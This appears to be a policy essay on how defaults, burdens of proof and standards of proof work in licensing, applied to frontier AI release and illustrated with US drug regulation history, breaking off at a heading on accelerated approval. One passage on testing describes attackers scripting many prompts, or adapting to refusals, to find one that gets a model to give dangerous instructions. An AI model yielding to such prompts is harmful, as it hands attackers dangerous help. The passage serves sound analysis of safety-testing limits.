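# Default Presumptions and the Burden of Proof in Licensing Frontier AI Releases

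## What a default and a burden of proof do in a licensing system

A licensing system is a set of legal rules under which nobody may sell a product, or carry on an activity, without permission from a public authority. Governments license medicines, nuclear reactors, pesticides and some exports this way. In all these fields, the evidence sometimes shows neither that a product is safe nor that it is dangerous, and the authority must still approve or refuse it. The outcome in such a case is the system's default. It determines whether the system tends to make wrongful approvals, which release products that the authority should have stopped, or wrongful refusals, which stop or delay products that should have gone ahead.

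The same choice arises for the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. It has been pressing since June 2026, when a US government suspension order led the developer Anthropic to switch off two models already in use (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The government lifted the restrictions within three weeks, according to Miller (2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

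### Licences, disclosure and liability

The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), which governs how US federal agencies make decisions, defines a licence broadly, to include any permit, certificate, approval, registration or "other form of permission". *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) treats registration, licensing, disclosure and auditing as separate instruments, but a registration that an agency can refuse is effectively a licence, because the power to refuse is what distinguishes licensing. An agency needs rules and resources to use that power. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same research, lists a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for testing before sale, and estimates that these would take months or years to set up.

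A duty to disclose can also apply before release, but it leaves the decision with the company. California's frontier AI law of September 2025, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, is a good example. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a report on a new frontier model no later than the moment of release, and a large developer must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. No official has to approve the report. A developer that truthfully published an alarming assessment could release the model the same day, unless its own safety framework ruled that out. (The law does bind large developers to their frameworks, but the developers write them.)

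Under liability, a company can sell what it likes, but it pays damages afterwards if its product hurts someone and a court holds it responsible. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four considerations for choosing between liability and safety rules that apply in advance: whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that significant hazards to health or the environment generally require direct regulation.

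For frontier AI, some of these considerations favour rules in advance and others favour liability. The Californian law defines catastrophic risk by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It vets developers as "large" at $500 million of yearly revenue, so a company could be well above that threshold and still be unable to pay for one such incident. That favours rules in advance. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, argued for taking licensing seriously but conceded that expertise in machine learning sits in industry and universities and that the federal government lacks it. That lack of expertise favours liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators misjudge risks and companies sometimes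 escape paying for harm.

The European Union's Services Directive of 2006 sets a legal test for choosing between advance permission and later checks. A member state may require businesses that provide services to get prior authorisation only if no milder measure would achieve its aim. The main example, given in the section headed *Authorisations*, is a case where an inspection after the fact "would take place too late to be genuinely effective".

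### The default, the two burdens, the standard and the silence rule

People often use "burden of proof" for several rules at once. An invented product helps to pull them apart. A small company wants to sell a new sealant for kitchen worktops, and the law permits this if the sealant gives off no harmful vapour. The terms are strict. The company may sell nothing before approval. It must supply the test results, and it must persuade the authority, which has to be at least 90% confident that the sealant is safe. If the authority has not answered within 180 days, the application fails. The company pays for a short laboratory test, which leaves the authority's scientists 60% confident that the sealant is safe, and the authority refuses. (Real statutes seldom give percentages. The numbers only make the comparison exact.)

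The default is the outcome that follows when the decision-maker does nothing or the evidence is inconclusive. The sealant faces a presumption of denial, under which a product may not go on sale unless the applicant shows that it meets the standard. Under a presumption of approval, a product may go on sale unless the authority shows cause to stop it. Most of the rules below put one presumption or the other into law, and a statute can mix them. If legislators changed only the starting position, so that the company could sell while the authority deliberated, the authority would still refuse in the end, but the sealant would already be in several thousand kitchens.

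The burden of production is the duty to supply the evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an economic article on court procedure, describes the purpose of such a rule as dividing the work of presenting evidence, since the party with the burden loses if nobody presents any. The rule also affects which evidence comes into existence. Suppose a four-month study in real kitchens would raise the scientists' confidence to 95%, but the company cannot afford it. If the law moves only the burden of production to the authority, the authority runs the study and the sealant passes, although the company still has the burden of persuasion. If the study's results had been bad, the sealant would have failed.

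The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence does not settle the question. The US Supreme Court decided who bears it in disability benefit claims in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, had claimed benefits for black lung disease. Under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The judge found the two sides' evidence equally strong and awarded the benefits. The Supreme Court held the rule unlawful by six votes to three. The Administrative Procedure Act places the burden of proof on the "proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise, and the Court held that "burden of proof" meant the burden of persuasion when Congress passed the act in 1946. Ondecko's award therefore could not stand on the same evidence.

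Moving this burden means the sealant is allowed too, because the authority would have to be 90% confident that the sealant is harmful and is only 40% confident.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. If the law required the company to show only that the sealant is more likely safe than not, 60% would be enough for the authority to approve it.

The effect of a standard of proof depends on who bears the burden of persuasion. Let *p* be the authority's confidence that the product is safe, and *s* the standard. A company that bears the burden wins if *p* is at least *s*. An authority that bears the burden can stop the product only if its confidence in harm, 1 − *p*, is at least *s*. When *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*, neither side can prove its case, so whoever bears the burden loses. With a standard of 50%, that happens only when the evidence is evenly balanced, as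 in Ondecko's case. With a standard of 90%, it happens everywhere between 10% and 90%, where most hard applications probably fall. A higher standard therefore blocks more products if the company has to meet it, but lets more through if the authority does.

The silence rule determines what happens if the authority misses its deadline. If staff shortages leave the sealant's file unread on day 180, the application fails under the original terms. If the law instead treats silence as consent, the sealant goes on sale without anyone having weighed the evidence. ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts, found that most legal systems use deemed refusal for some matters and deemed approval for others. The Services Directive makes deemed approval the general rule for services but lets states depart from it for overriding reasons of public interest. Poland has also introduced deemed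 approval for selected business applications, according to gov.pl's *Silent Approval Procedure*.

### Practice and withdrawal

The default written in a law can differ from the one companies face in practice. The Services Directive's clock starts only when the applicant has submitted every document, and the authority may extend the period once. An official who keeps finding gaps in the file can therefore delay approval for a long time without refusing it. In other cases, a law forbids sales without proof of safety, but the authority grants conditional approvals, which let a company sell now if it promises to supply the missing evidence later. If such approvals become routine, the presumption of denial has eroded in practice, even though the law's wording has stayed the same or loosened only through exceptions.

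US policy on frontier AI has a gap of this kind. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to some models. The order also states that nothing in that part of it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Formally, then, a developer may release a model without asking. But McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a law firm's note to clients, warned that the scheme could still affect developers' competitive position and their chances of working with the government. A developer that wants federal contracts might well treat the voluntary review as compulsory. Anthropic's two models were suspended ten days after the order.

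The burden of proof may shift to the agency once a product is on the market. In a formal hearing under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company applying for a licence is the proponent and has to make the case for it. If the agency wants to withdraw the licence, the most natural reading is that the agency is the proponent and has to make the case for withdrawal, unless the statute for that product provides otherwise. At 60% confidence, the sealant could not enter the market, but if it had entered years earlier under a laxer law, the authority could not remove it on the same evidence.

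There is some reason to treat withdrawing an approval differently from granting one. Customers come to depend on a product, and years of use yield evidence that no test before sale could supply. But treating the two differently makes a wrongful approval harder to correct than it was to make, and it rewards companies for getting approved early. Paperwork can add to this effect. Under the Services Directive, an authority must give full reasons for refusing or withdrawing an authorisation, but not for granting one.

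### Frontier models, developers and release

In ordinary use, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, but a law needs a more precise definition. SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used to adjust the model later. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, uses the same threshold, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the SB 53 threshold, and can also cover models trained with fewer.

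Counting operations lets a developer estimate the total before training begins and know whether the law will apply. The weakness, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, is that computing power is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, capable models can fall below the threshold. Executive Order 14409 relies on capability instead. A classified test measures skill in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered". The choice of definition therefore assigns part of the burden of production. A developer can count its own operations, but under the order the government must test a model before designating it.

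The developer is whoever trains the model. SB 53 counts anyone who has started training a frontier model as a developer, and the RAISE Act excludes companies that only use, host or build on models made by others. Legal duties therefore fall on the company that knows how the model was made, even if most people use the model through another company's product.

Release means making a model available outside the developer, and it takes three main forms. In a limited preview, selected partners get access. With public access, anyone can use the model through a website or a programming interface, while the model stays on computers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter a copy. A developer can end a preview or shut off public access within hours, but it cannot recall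 weights that others have copied. A power to withdraw published weights therefore has little effect, and almost all control has to come before publication.

Laws differ on which of these steps counts. Under SB 53, giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Under the voluntary American scheme, the government gets access for up to 30 days, before the model is released to "trusted partners" and so before even a limited preview.

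A release gate is any rule that a model must satisfy before release, whether a government or the developer sets it. Licensing could also begin earlier. Smith describes possible licences for training models and for the computing clusters used to do it, and argues that rules on deployment alone would miss a model that a foreign state stole during training.

### Questions to put to a licensing regime

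Six questions bring out how a regime treats uncertainty, whatever it licenses.

1. **Who must prove what?** The applicant may have to show that a product is safe, or that its benefits outweigh its risks, or the authority may have to show that it is dangerous. The party that runs the tests need not be the party that loses if they are inconclusive.
2. **To what standard?** Statutes tend to use phrases such as "reasonable assurance", and the authority's habits then supply much of the meaning.
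3. **What does silence mean?** The answer depends on when the clock starts and who can stop it, as well as on what happens when it runs out.
4. **Who pays for the review?** The Services Directive limits fees to the cost of the procedure. Fees let an authority hire staff as applications grow, but they also make it depend on the companies it judges.
5. **Which exceptions exist?** Emergencies, research and conditional approvals are common grounds, and a wide exception can matter more than the rule.
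6. **Who decides on withdrawal?** It matters, too, whether that body must prove harm or the company must prove safety again, and whether sales continue in the meantime.

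## How to weigh wrongful approval against wrongful refusal

The sealant in the last section failed at a standard of 90% and would have passed at 50%. To choose between those standards, legislators have to decide how bad a wrongful approval is compared with a wrongful refusal. Simple algebra turns that judgement into a cut-off.

### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the probability that releasing a product is harmful. (The last section used the letter for confidence in safety, which is 1 minus this *p*.) Let *A* be the loss from a wrongful approval and *R* the loss from a wrongful refusal, and suppose that a correct decision costs nothing. An authority that approves is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *pA*. If it refuses, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*R*. Approval is the better choice when

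*pA* < (1 − *p*)*R*, which is the same as *p* < *R*/(*A* + *R*).

If the loss from a wrongful approval is 99 and the loss from a wrongful refusal is 1, the authority should approve only when the chance of harm is below a threshold of 1%. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the authority should approve anything that is more likely safe than harmful. The sealant has a 40% chance of harm, so it would be approved if the losses were equal, but it is far above the threshold at 99 to 1.

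The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from any standard of proof how many times worse a wrongful approval is assumed to be than a wrongful refusal. Legislators rarely state this ratio. A standard of 90% confidence in safety, for example, sets a 10% threshold for harm, which is right only if a wrongful approval is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

High stakes alone do not justify a strict standard, because multiplying both losses by a thousand does not change the threshold. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) makes this point about criminal trials, where lawyers often defend the strict standard by citing the high stakes. Kaplow's condition for the best cut-off in licensing amounts to the same formula. He adds that a harmful product usually has some benefit too, so stopping it gains the harm avoided minus the benefit lost. If the benefit is *B* whether or not the product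 is harmful, and the harm is *H*, then *A* is *H* − *B*, *R* is *B*, and the threshold is *B*/*H*. A product that could do 20 times as much harm as good should go ahead only if the chance of harm is below 5%.

In American civil courts, the more probable side ordinarily wins. That rule suits licensing only if wrongful approval and wrongful refusal do equal harm, which Kaplow thinks would happen only by coincidence. He gives the example of a driving test, where the examiner should want much more confidence in someone who will drive lorries full of hazardous substances than in someone who will drive a family car.

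Kaplow also insists that a licensing authority should consider what share of applications are harmful. Suppose the threshold is 10%. If one application in ten is harmful, an application with no useful evidence sits exactly at the threshold. If half are harmful, reaching the threshold takes evidence that is nine times as likely to come from a safe product as from a harmful one. Kaplow sees licensing as the same kind of problem as reading a medical test result, where ignoring such base rates would be an obvious mistake, though some lawyers dislike using them in court. For a new type of product, however, there is no long record of past applications from which to estimate the rate.

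### Estimating the losses: drug trials

Finding values for *A* and *R* is harder than the algebra. Medicine has some of the best data for this. Designers of drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass by luck, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the chance that would minimise the expected harm to patients from errors. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.) They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the convention, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the convention.

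*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), an earlier version of the work, sets out the method in detail. Montazerhodjat and Lo measured the loss from rejecting an effective drug by the severity of the disease, on a scale from 0 to 1. Severity is the number of deaths plus the years that patients live with disability, divided by the number of deaths plus the number of people with the disease. They applied the same measure to the side effects of medical treatment in general, got 0.07, and used that as the loss from approving an ineffective drug. They assumed that half of the drugs entering such trials work. They also counted as losses each trial's exposure of patients to a useless drug and the time it kept a good drug off the market, so the best number of patients varied as well.

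| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug | Best number of patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

These percentages give the chance that an ineffective drug passes, whereas *p* is the chance that the drug under review is ineffective. We get the threshold for *p* by putting the severities into the formula. For pancreatic cancer it is 0.71/(0.07 + 0.71), or about 91%, so the authority should approve a drug even if it is 90% likely to be ineffective. For prostate cancer the threshold is about 42%.

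I would not read the 91% as advice, because it depends heavily on the 0.07, which is an average across all medical treatment. If a particular cancer drug were five times as toxic as that, the threshold would fall to about 67%. Montazerhodjat and Lo accept that data from earlier trials of the same drug would give a better figure. The assumption that half the drugs work is also unreliable, because companies would have more reason to submit weak drugs if more than a quarter of useless ones were approved. Kaplow makes the general point that the prospect of approval or refusal changes what companies develop, and a good threshold has to allow for that.

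The more robust result is that one fixed standard cannot suit every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the conventional 2.5% trial to find the kind of disease it would suit, which was a mild and rare one with a severity of 0.02 to 0.04 and between about 15,000 and 25,000 patients.

An authority may also weigh the two losses differently from the public. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece that drew on this research, argues that the FDA leans towards delay because newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug, while nobody can identify the patients who died waiting for a good one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) argue more moderately that the agency does balance risks and benefits, as it should, but that behavioural biases distort the balance. If either account is right, officials may be applying a stricter threshold than the legislature intended.

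### When the default decides the case

In Kaplow's model of licensing, the default decides a case only when the likelihood of harm exactly equals the threshold, because the tribunal can always work out that likelihood and compare the two. Real authorities often cannot work out how likely harm is.

Sometimes nobody can estimate *p* precisely. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and one credible group of experts puts the chance of harm at 0.2% while another puts it at 5%. Under the formula, the lower figure leads to approval and the higher one to refusal. The ordinary average is 2.6%, which leads to refusal. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is 1%, which is a tie. Few officials would want to defend in court a decision that depended on the choice of averaging method. They are more likely to fall back on the default, so the legislature's choice of default matters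 most for the products people know least about.

The default also matters when one side holds the evidence. A company that has tested its product knows the results, and the authority may not. Under a presumption of approval, a company with bad results does best by keeping quiet. If the presumption is denial, a company that submits nothing is refused, so one with good results will hand them over, and the authority can reasonably suspect one that does not. Hay and Spier (1997) add, writing about court procedure, that a well-placed burden of proof can minimize the total spent on gathering evidence. That is a reason to put the burden of production on whoever already has the evidence or can get it most cheaply, which for a new AI model is usually the developer.

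### Why safety costs more to prove than danger

No number of successful tests can prove that a product never fails, though a single failure can disprove it. A run of tests without a failure can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and statisticians have a simple rule for calculating that limit.

If a product fails at a rate *q*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance is 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/*n*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback call this "rule of three" very accurate when *n* is large, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is no higher than 0.1%, a company therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. A limit of one in a million requires about three million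 trials.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains the rule to surgeons, who may call a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. After 30 operations without a particular complication, a surgeon can rule out only rates above about 10%.

Showing that a product is too dangerous can take far fewer trials than showing that it is safe enough. If the permitted failure rate is 0.1%, an authority could plan a test of 51 trials and reject the product if it failed even once, because a product that met the limit would have less than a 5% chance of failing during the test. The company would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, around 60 times as many, to show that the product meets the limit. If one of those trials failed, it would need about 4,750 trials in total, with no second failure, to support the same limit.

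This asymmetry holds for failures that are obvious when they happen. If a chemical slightly raises the rate of a common cancer, nobody can tell which cases it caused, so proving danger may take as large a study as proving safety.

A low failure rate also doesn't guarantee a low *p*. A product that fails once in 1,000 uses will fail about 1,000 times in a million. Whether those failures make its release harmful depends on how much harm each one causes.

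O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* lists the conditions for the rule of three: the trials must be independent, each must have only two possible outcomes, and the probability of failure must stay constant. Crash tests and drug trials can come close to meeting these conditions. Tests of whether an AI model will refuse dangerous requests often do not, because the people making those requests adapt. Suppose one in every 10,000 prompts of a certain kind gets a model to give dangerous instructions. A developer that tries 3,000 such prompts at random has about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker who runs 50,000 of them through a script is over 99% likely to find one that works, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer. Once that prompt is on a public forum, the failure rate may be close to 100% among users who copy it, even though the developer tested honestly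 and calculated correctly.

The developer's tests may also not be independent. Three thousand rewordings of one request provide much less evidence than 3,000 different requests, since a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the others. So a regulator can learn from the 3/*n* bound about ordinary users whose requests resemble the test set, but very little about determined attackers.

### Who controls the research

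The analysis so far has treated the amount of evidence as fixed, but in practice a company decides how long to keep testing, and the rules of approval affect that decision. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this with two players. A company pays for research and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. An evaluator gains from a good product, loses from a bad one, and pays nothing for the research. Both see the results as they come in. In the notation used here, the evaluator breaks even on approval when the probability that the product is good reaches *A*/(*A* + *R*), which is the threshold formula restated in terms of the probability that the product is good.

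Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of organising approval, which they match to stages in the history of American drug regulation. In one, the company chooses when to apply, can apply only once, and gets a yes or a no. It stops testing as soon as confidence reaches the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 90%, 45 products in every 100 are good, and research is free. The company can then get 50 products approved, including all 45 good ones and 5 bad ones. There are no wrongful refusals, but the evaluator gains nothing overall, because at a cut-off of 90% the losses from the 5 bad products cancel the gains from the 45 good ones.

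In another arrangement, the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence, so fewer bad products get through. But a company that has to meet a higher standard and pay for every extra test gives up sooner when early results are disappointing, and some of the products it abandons are good. The official in the last section who keeps finding gaps in the file causes this kind of loss.

The evaluator does better by committing in advance to a published standard. Henry and Ottaviani show that the best such standard is more lenient than the one the evaluator would apply case by case, because a more lenient standard gives companies a reason to keep testing. Both sides are better off than when the evaluator can keep asking for more evidence.

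If research is free and delay does no harm, a strong evaluator can insist on full information and avoid both kinds of error. But when research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that society does better by leaving the company in control, because the strong evaluator causes too many wrongful refusals. They also find that an agency that counts the company's research costs as costs to society may want a tougher standard to discourage trials that are not worth running, a reason that has little to do with keeping out bad products.

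I think the case for company control is weaker for frontier AI than for drugs. In the basic model, the evaluator represents the people who use the product, and the losses fall on them. But when an AI system helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital never agreed to the risk, so an evaluator acting only for users would set its cut-off too low. The basic model also requires honest reporting of results. The finding about published standards, however, does not depend on company control and applies to any regulator that can choose between announcing its tests in advance and deciding them as it goes.

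### The precautionary principle

Many environmental lawyers reject balancing expected losses when the science is uncertain. The mild form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious threat. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, states roughly this principle and calls only for cost-effective measures. This form is compatible with the threshold formula. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, states a stronger form that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, which is a presumption of denial in the terms used here.

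The principle sets no standard for how much proof is enough. If any chance of harm justifies refusal, the threshold is zero, which is the formula's result if wrongful refusals do no harm.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked this strong version, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He objected that refusal carries risks too. Keeping a drug off the market leaves people ill, and refusing a nuclear plant may mean burning more coal. If the principle forbids any step that might do serious harm, it forbids both approving the drug and refusing it, so it gives no guidance. Sunstein argues that people think it does give guidance because they notice some risks and overlook others, typically those of leaving things as they are.

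This seems right as a criticism of a zero threshold, but it is a weaker objection to the presumption of denial. Someone can accept that refusal has drawbacks and still think that approval would usually be worse.

A better reply from defenders of precaution is that some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a product has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it brings a benefit of 1, and if it is harmful, it does damage of 8. The threshold for refusal is 1/9, or about 11%, so the formula narrowly favours release, with an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Suppose also that a year of further study would show for certain whether the product is safe, but would reduce the benefit by a tenth. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, about eight times as much. The simple formula leaves out this option because it compares only final approval with final refusal.

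If the authority could instead release the product, watch it and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble, limiting the damage from a harmful one to 0.5, immediate release would be worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, and waiting would no longer be the better choice. So the case for precaution is strongest where nobody can undo a release and we would learn something by waiting. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic and irreversible harms.

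Irreversibility does not always favour refusal, because delay can also cause permanent losses, such as the death of a patient while an authority deliberates. The extra value of delay also depends on someone using the time to find out more, which a refusal does not guarantee.

Very large losses cause a different difficulty. If a wrongful approval would be a million times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold for *p* is about one in a million, and no realistic set of tests could show that *p* is that low. A presumption of denial then works as a ban until someone finds stronger evidence than a count of clean trials. People who doubt that the loss could be so large will see the ban as a wrongful refusal of almost everything. Testing the product will not settle this disagreement, because it is about *A*, the size of the loss.

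The argument for waiting applies fully to publishing an AI model's weights, which nobody can undo. Early release is easier to justify if the developer hosts the model and can shut it off, provided that someone would notice any harm in time and the harm would not be permanent.

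## Drug and medical device approval in the United States

From 1938 to 1962, a new medicine could go on sale in the United States if the government did not object in time. Since 1962, the FDA has had to approve each one first. Six decades of experience give some idea of how well this stricter default holds up when companies and patients want faster approval. A separate law covers medical devices, and most reach the market by passing a much easier test.

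### The 60-day rule and thalidomide

In 1937 a company in Tennessee sold a liquid antibacterial drug made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. No law had required the company to test the drug. The U.S. Congress (1938) responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to file an application with full reports of their safety tests before selling a new drug. The application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless officials postponed that date, which they could do only up to day 180.

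When officials ruled on an application, the law already required them to refuse it if the tests were inadequate, if the results did not show that the drug was safe, or if they had too little information to decide. The company therefore bore both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. Under the Act, the government had to prove a drug unsafe only after it went on sale, although Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe* describes the reviewer as having to do so to refuse an application. To suspend the drug, the government had to find that new evidence showed it to be unsafe, or that the application contained an untrue statement. If a reviewer let 60 days go by, the burden of persuasion moved from the company to the government.

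Frances Kelsey joined the FDA as a medical officer in 1960. The second application she reviewed was for thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, which the firm Richardson-Merrell wanted to sell in the United States. Kelsey and two colleagues found the file "incomplete in many respects", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The clinical reports were few and were mostly doctors' testimonials. A request for more information restarted the 60-day review period, and WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024) reports that Kelsey did this several times.

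In December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* published reports of nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide, and Kelsey then asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. Late in 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962, about 18 months after filing it, which was three times the longest postponement the statute allowed.

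Kelsey only had to keep finding that the company had not shown thalidomide to be safe, without proving that it was dangerous. This worked because she had time to read the file. Smithsonian Magazine's *Woman Who Stood Between America and Epidemic Birth Defects* notes that she had no backlog yet, and that she remembered at least one drug going to market automatically when its 60 days ran out.

Thalidomide reached some American patients anyway. The 1938 Act exempted drugs that companies supplied to experts for investigation, and Merrell used that exemption to distribute more than 2.5 million tablets through over 1,000 doctors. The FDA later confirmed 17 affected births in the United States, some involving tablets bought abroad.

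### What the 1962 law changed

Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 children worldwide, and the news revived a drug bill that had been struggling in Congress. Under the resulting *Drug Amendments of 1962*, the FDA's silence no longer allowed a new drug onto the market, and companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| What the company had to show | Safety | Safety, and "substantial evidence" of effectiveness |
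| Effect of official silence | The drug could go on sale after 60 days | The drug stayed off the market |
| Time limit for officials | 60 days, or up to 180 with a postponement | 180 days to approve or offer a hearing, longer by agreement |
| Main grounds for removing a drug | New evidence showed that it was unsafe | New evidence showed that it was unsafe, or left its safety or effectiveness unproven |

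The law defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. This definition is mostly about the kind of evidence, so favorable letters from doctors would not meet it, however many there were. The FDA took the plural "investigations" to mean that a company normally needed at least two successful trials.

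Congress applied the effectiveness test to drugs that had entered the market since 1938 on safety evidence alone (the last row of the table), which mattered as much as the silence rule. By 1984, the FDA had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 such products ineffective. In *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court described how the FDA withdrew approval of one company's citrus bioflavonoid products after the company offered no controlled studies of them. Under the 1938 wording, the agency would have needed evidence that the products were unsafe. Congress also tightened the exemption that Merrell had used. The FDA could now require animal tests before human ones, and doctors generally had to get their patients' consent.

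Today a company may start testing a drug in people 30 days after sending the FDA its laboratory and animal results, unless the agency objects. The agency's silence doesn't permit sales, however, because the current statute, the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, forbids selling a drug without approval. To get approval, the company has to show that the drug is safe for the use on its label, that it works, and that the factory can make it reliably. "Safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks, so a toxic cancer drug can be approved where an equally toxic headache pill would be rejected.

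### User fees and review deadlines

By the late 1980s, the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began to pay fees for reviews, and in return the agency committed to target dates for completing them. Since 1997 the target has been ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

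A drug is not automatically approved when the FDA misses its review target, and the FDA can also meet the target by refusing approval, so the presumption of denial is formally intact. But the FDA is under budget pressure to meet its targets, because Congress has to renew its user fees every five years, next in 2027, and a poor record on deadlines would make renewal difficult.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. It also found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn from the market for safety reasons had risen only slightly, from 3.1% to 3.5%.

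Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared the approval times of all the new molecules that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, before and after the deadlines came in, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error* (2008) explains. Once there were deadlines, more drugs were approved in the last two months before they fell due. In the version of the study first published, 14% of these drugs were later withdrawn or given a "black box", the FDA's strongest printed warning, against 3% of drugs approved at other times.

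The FDA objected at once. Douglas Throckmorton, its deputy director for drugs, said the agency had tried and failed to confirm the numbers, according to In Vivo Blog's *FDA's Roadside Bombs and Insurgents* (2008). Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety. "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," she said in a statement quoted in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

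That July the researchers published a correction. Carpenter admitted that they had left out four or five black-box warnings, and said that the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. That made the deadline drugs about three times as likely to have problems, down from nearly five times in the first version. The percentages correspond to only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few warnings can change the result considerably.

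There is also a rival explanation. A drug with a puzzling side effect takes longer to review, so it tends to reach the deadline for the same reason that it later causes trouble. The argument continued over a follow-up study from 2012, which Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disputed. (Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the first study.)

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern without any official deadline. Drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and drugs approved in those surges later have more reports of hospitalisation, life-threatening incidents and death. *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the user-fee deadlines did not drive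 this effect. The FDA replied that, before the 1992 law, almost 40% of its approvals came in December, and that they have been more evenly spread since. Together, the two lines of research are fair evidence that hurried decisions are worse, but weaker evidence that the 1992 law is to blame.

### Accelerated approval and Aduhelm

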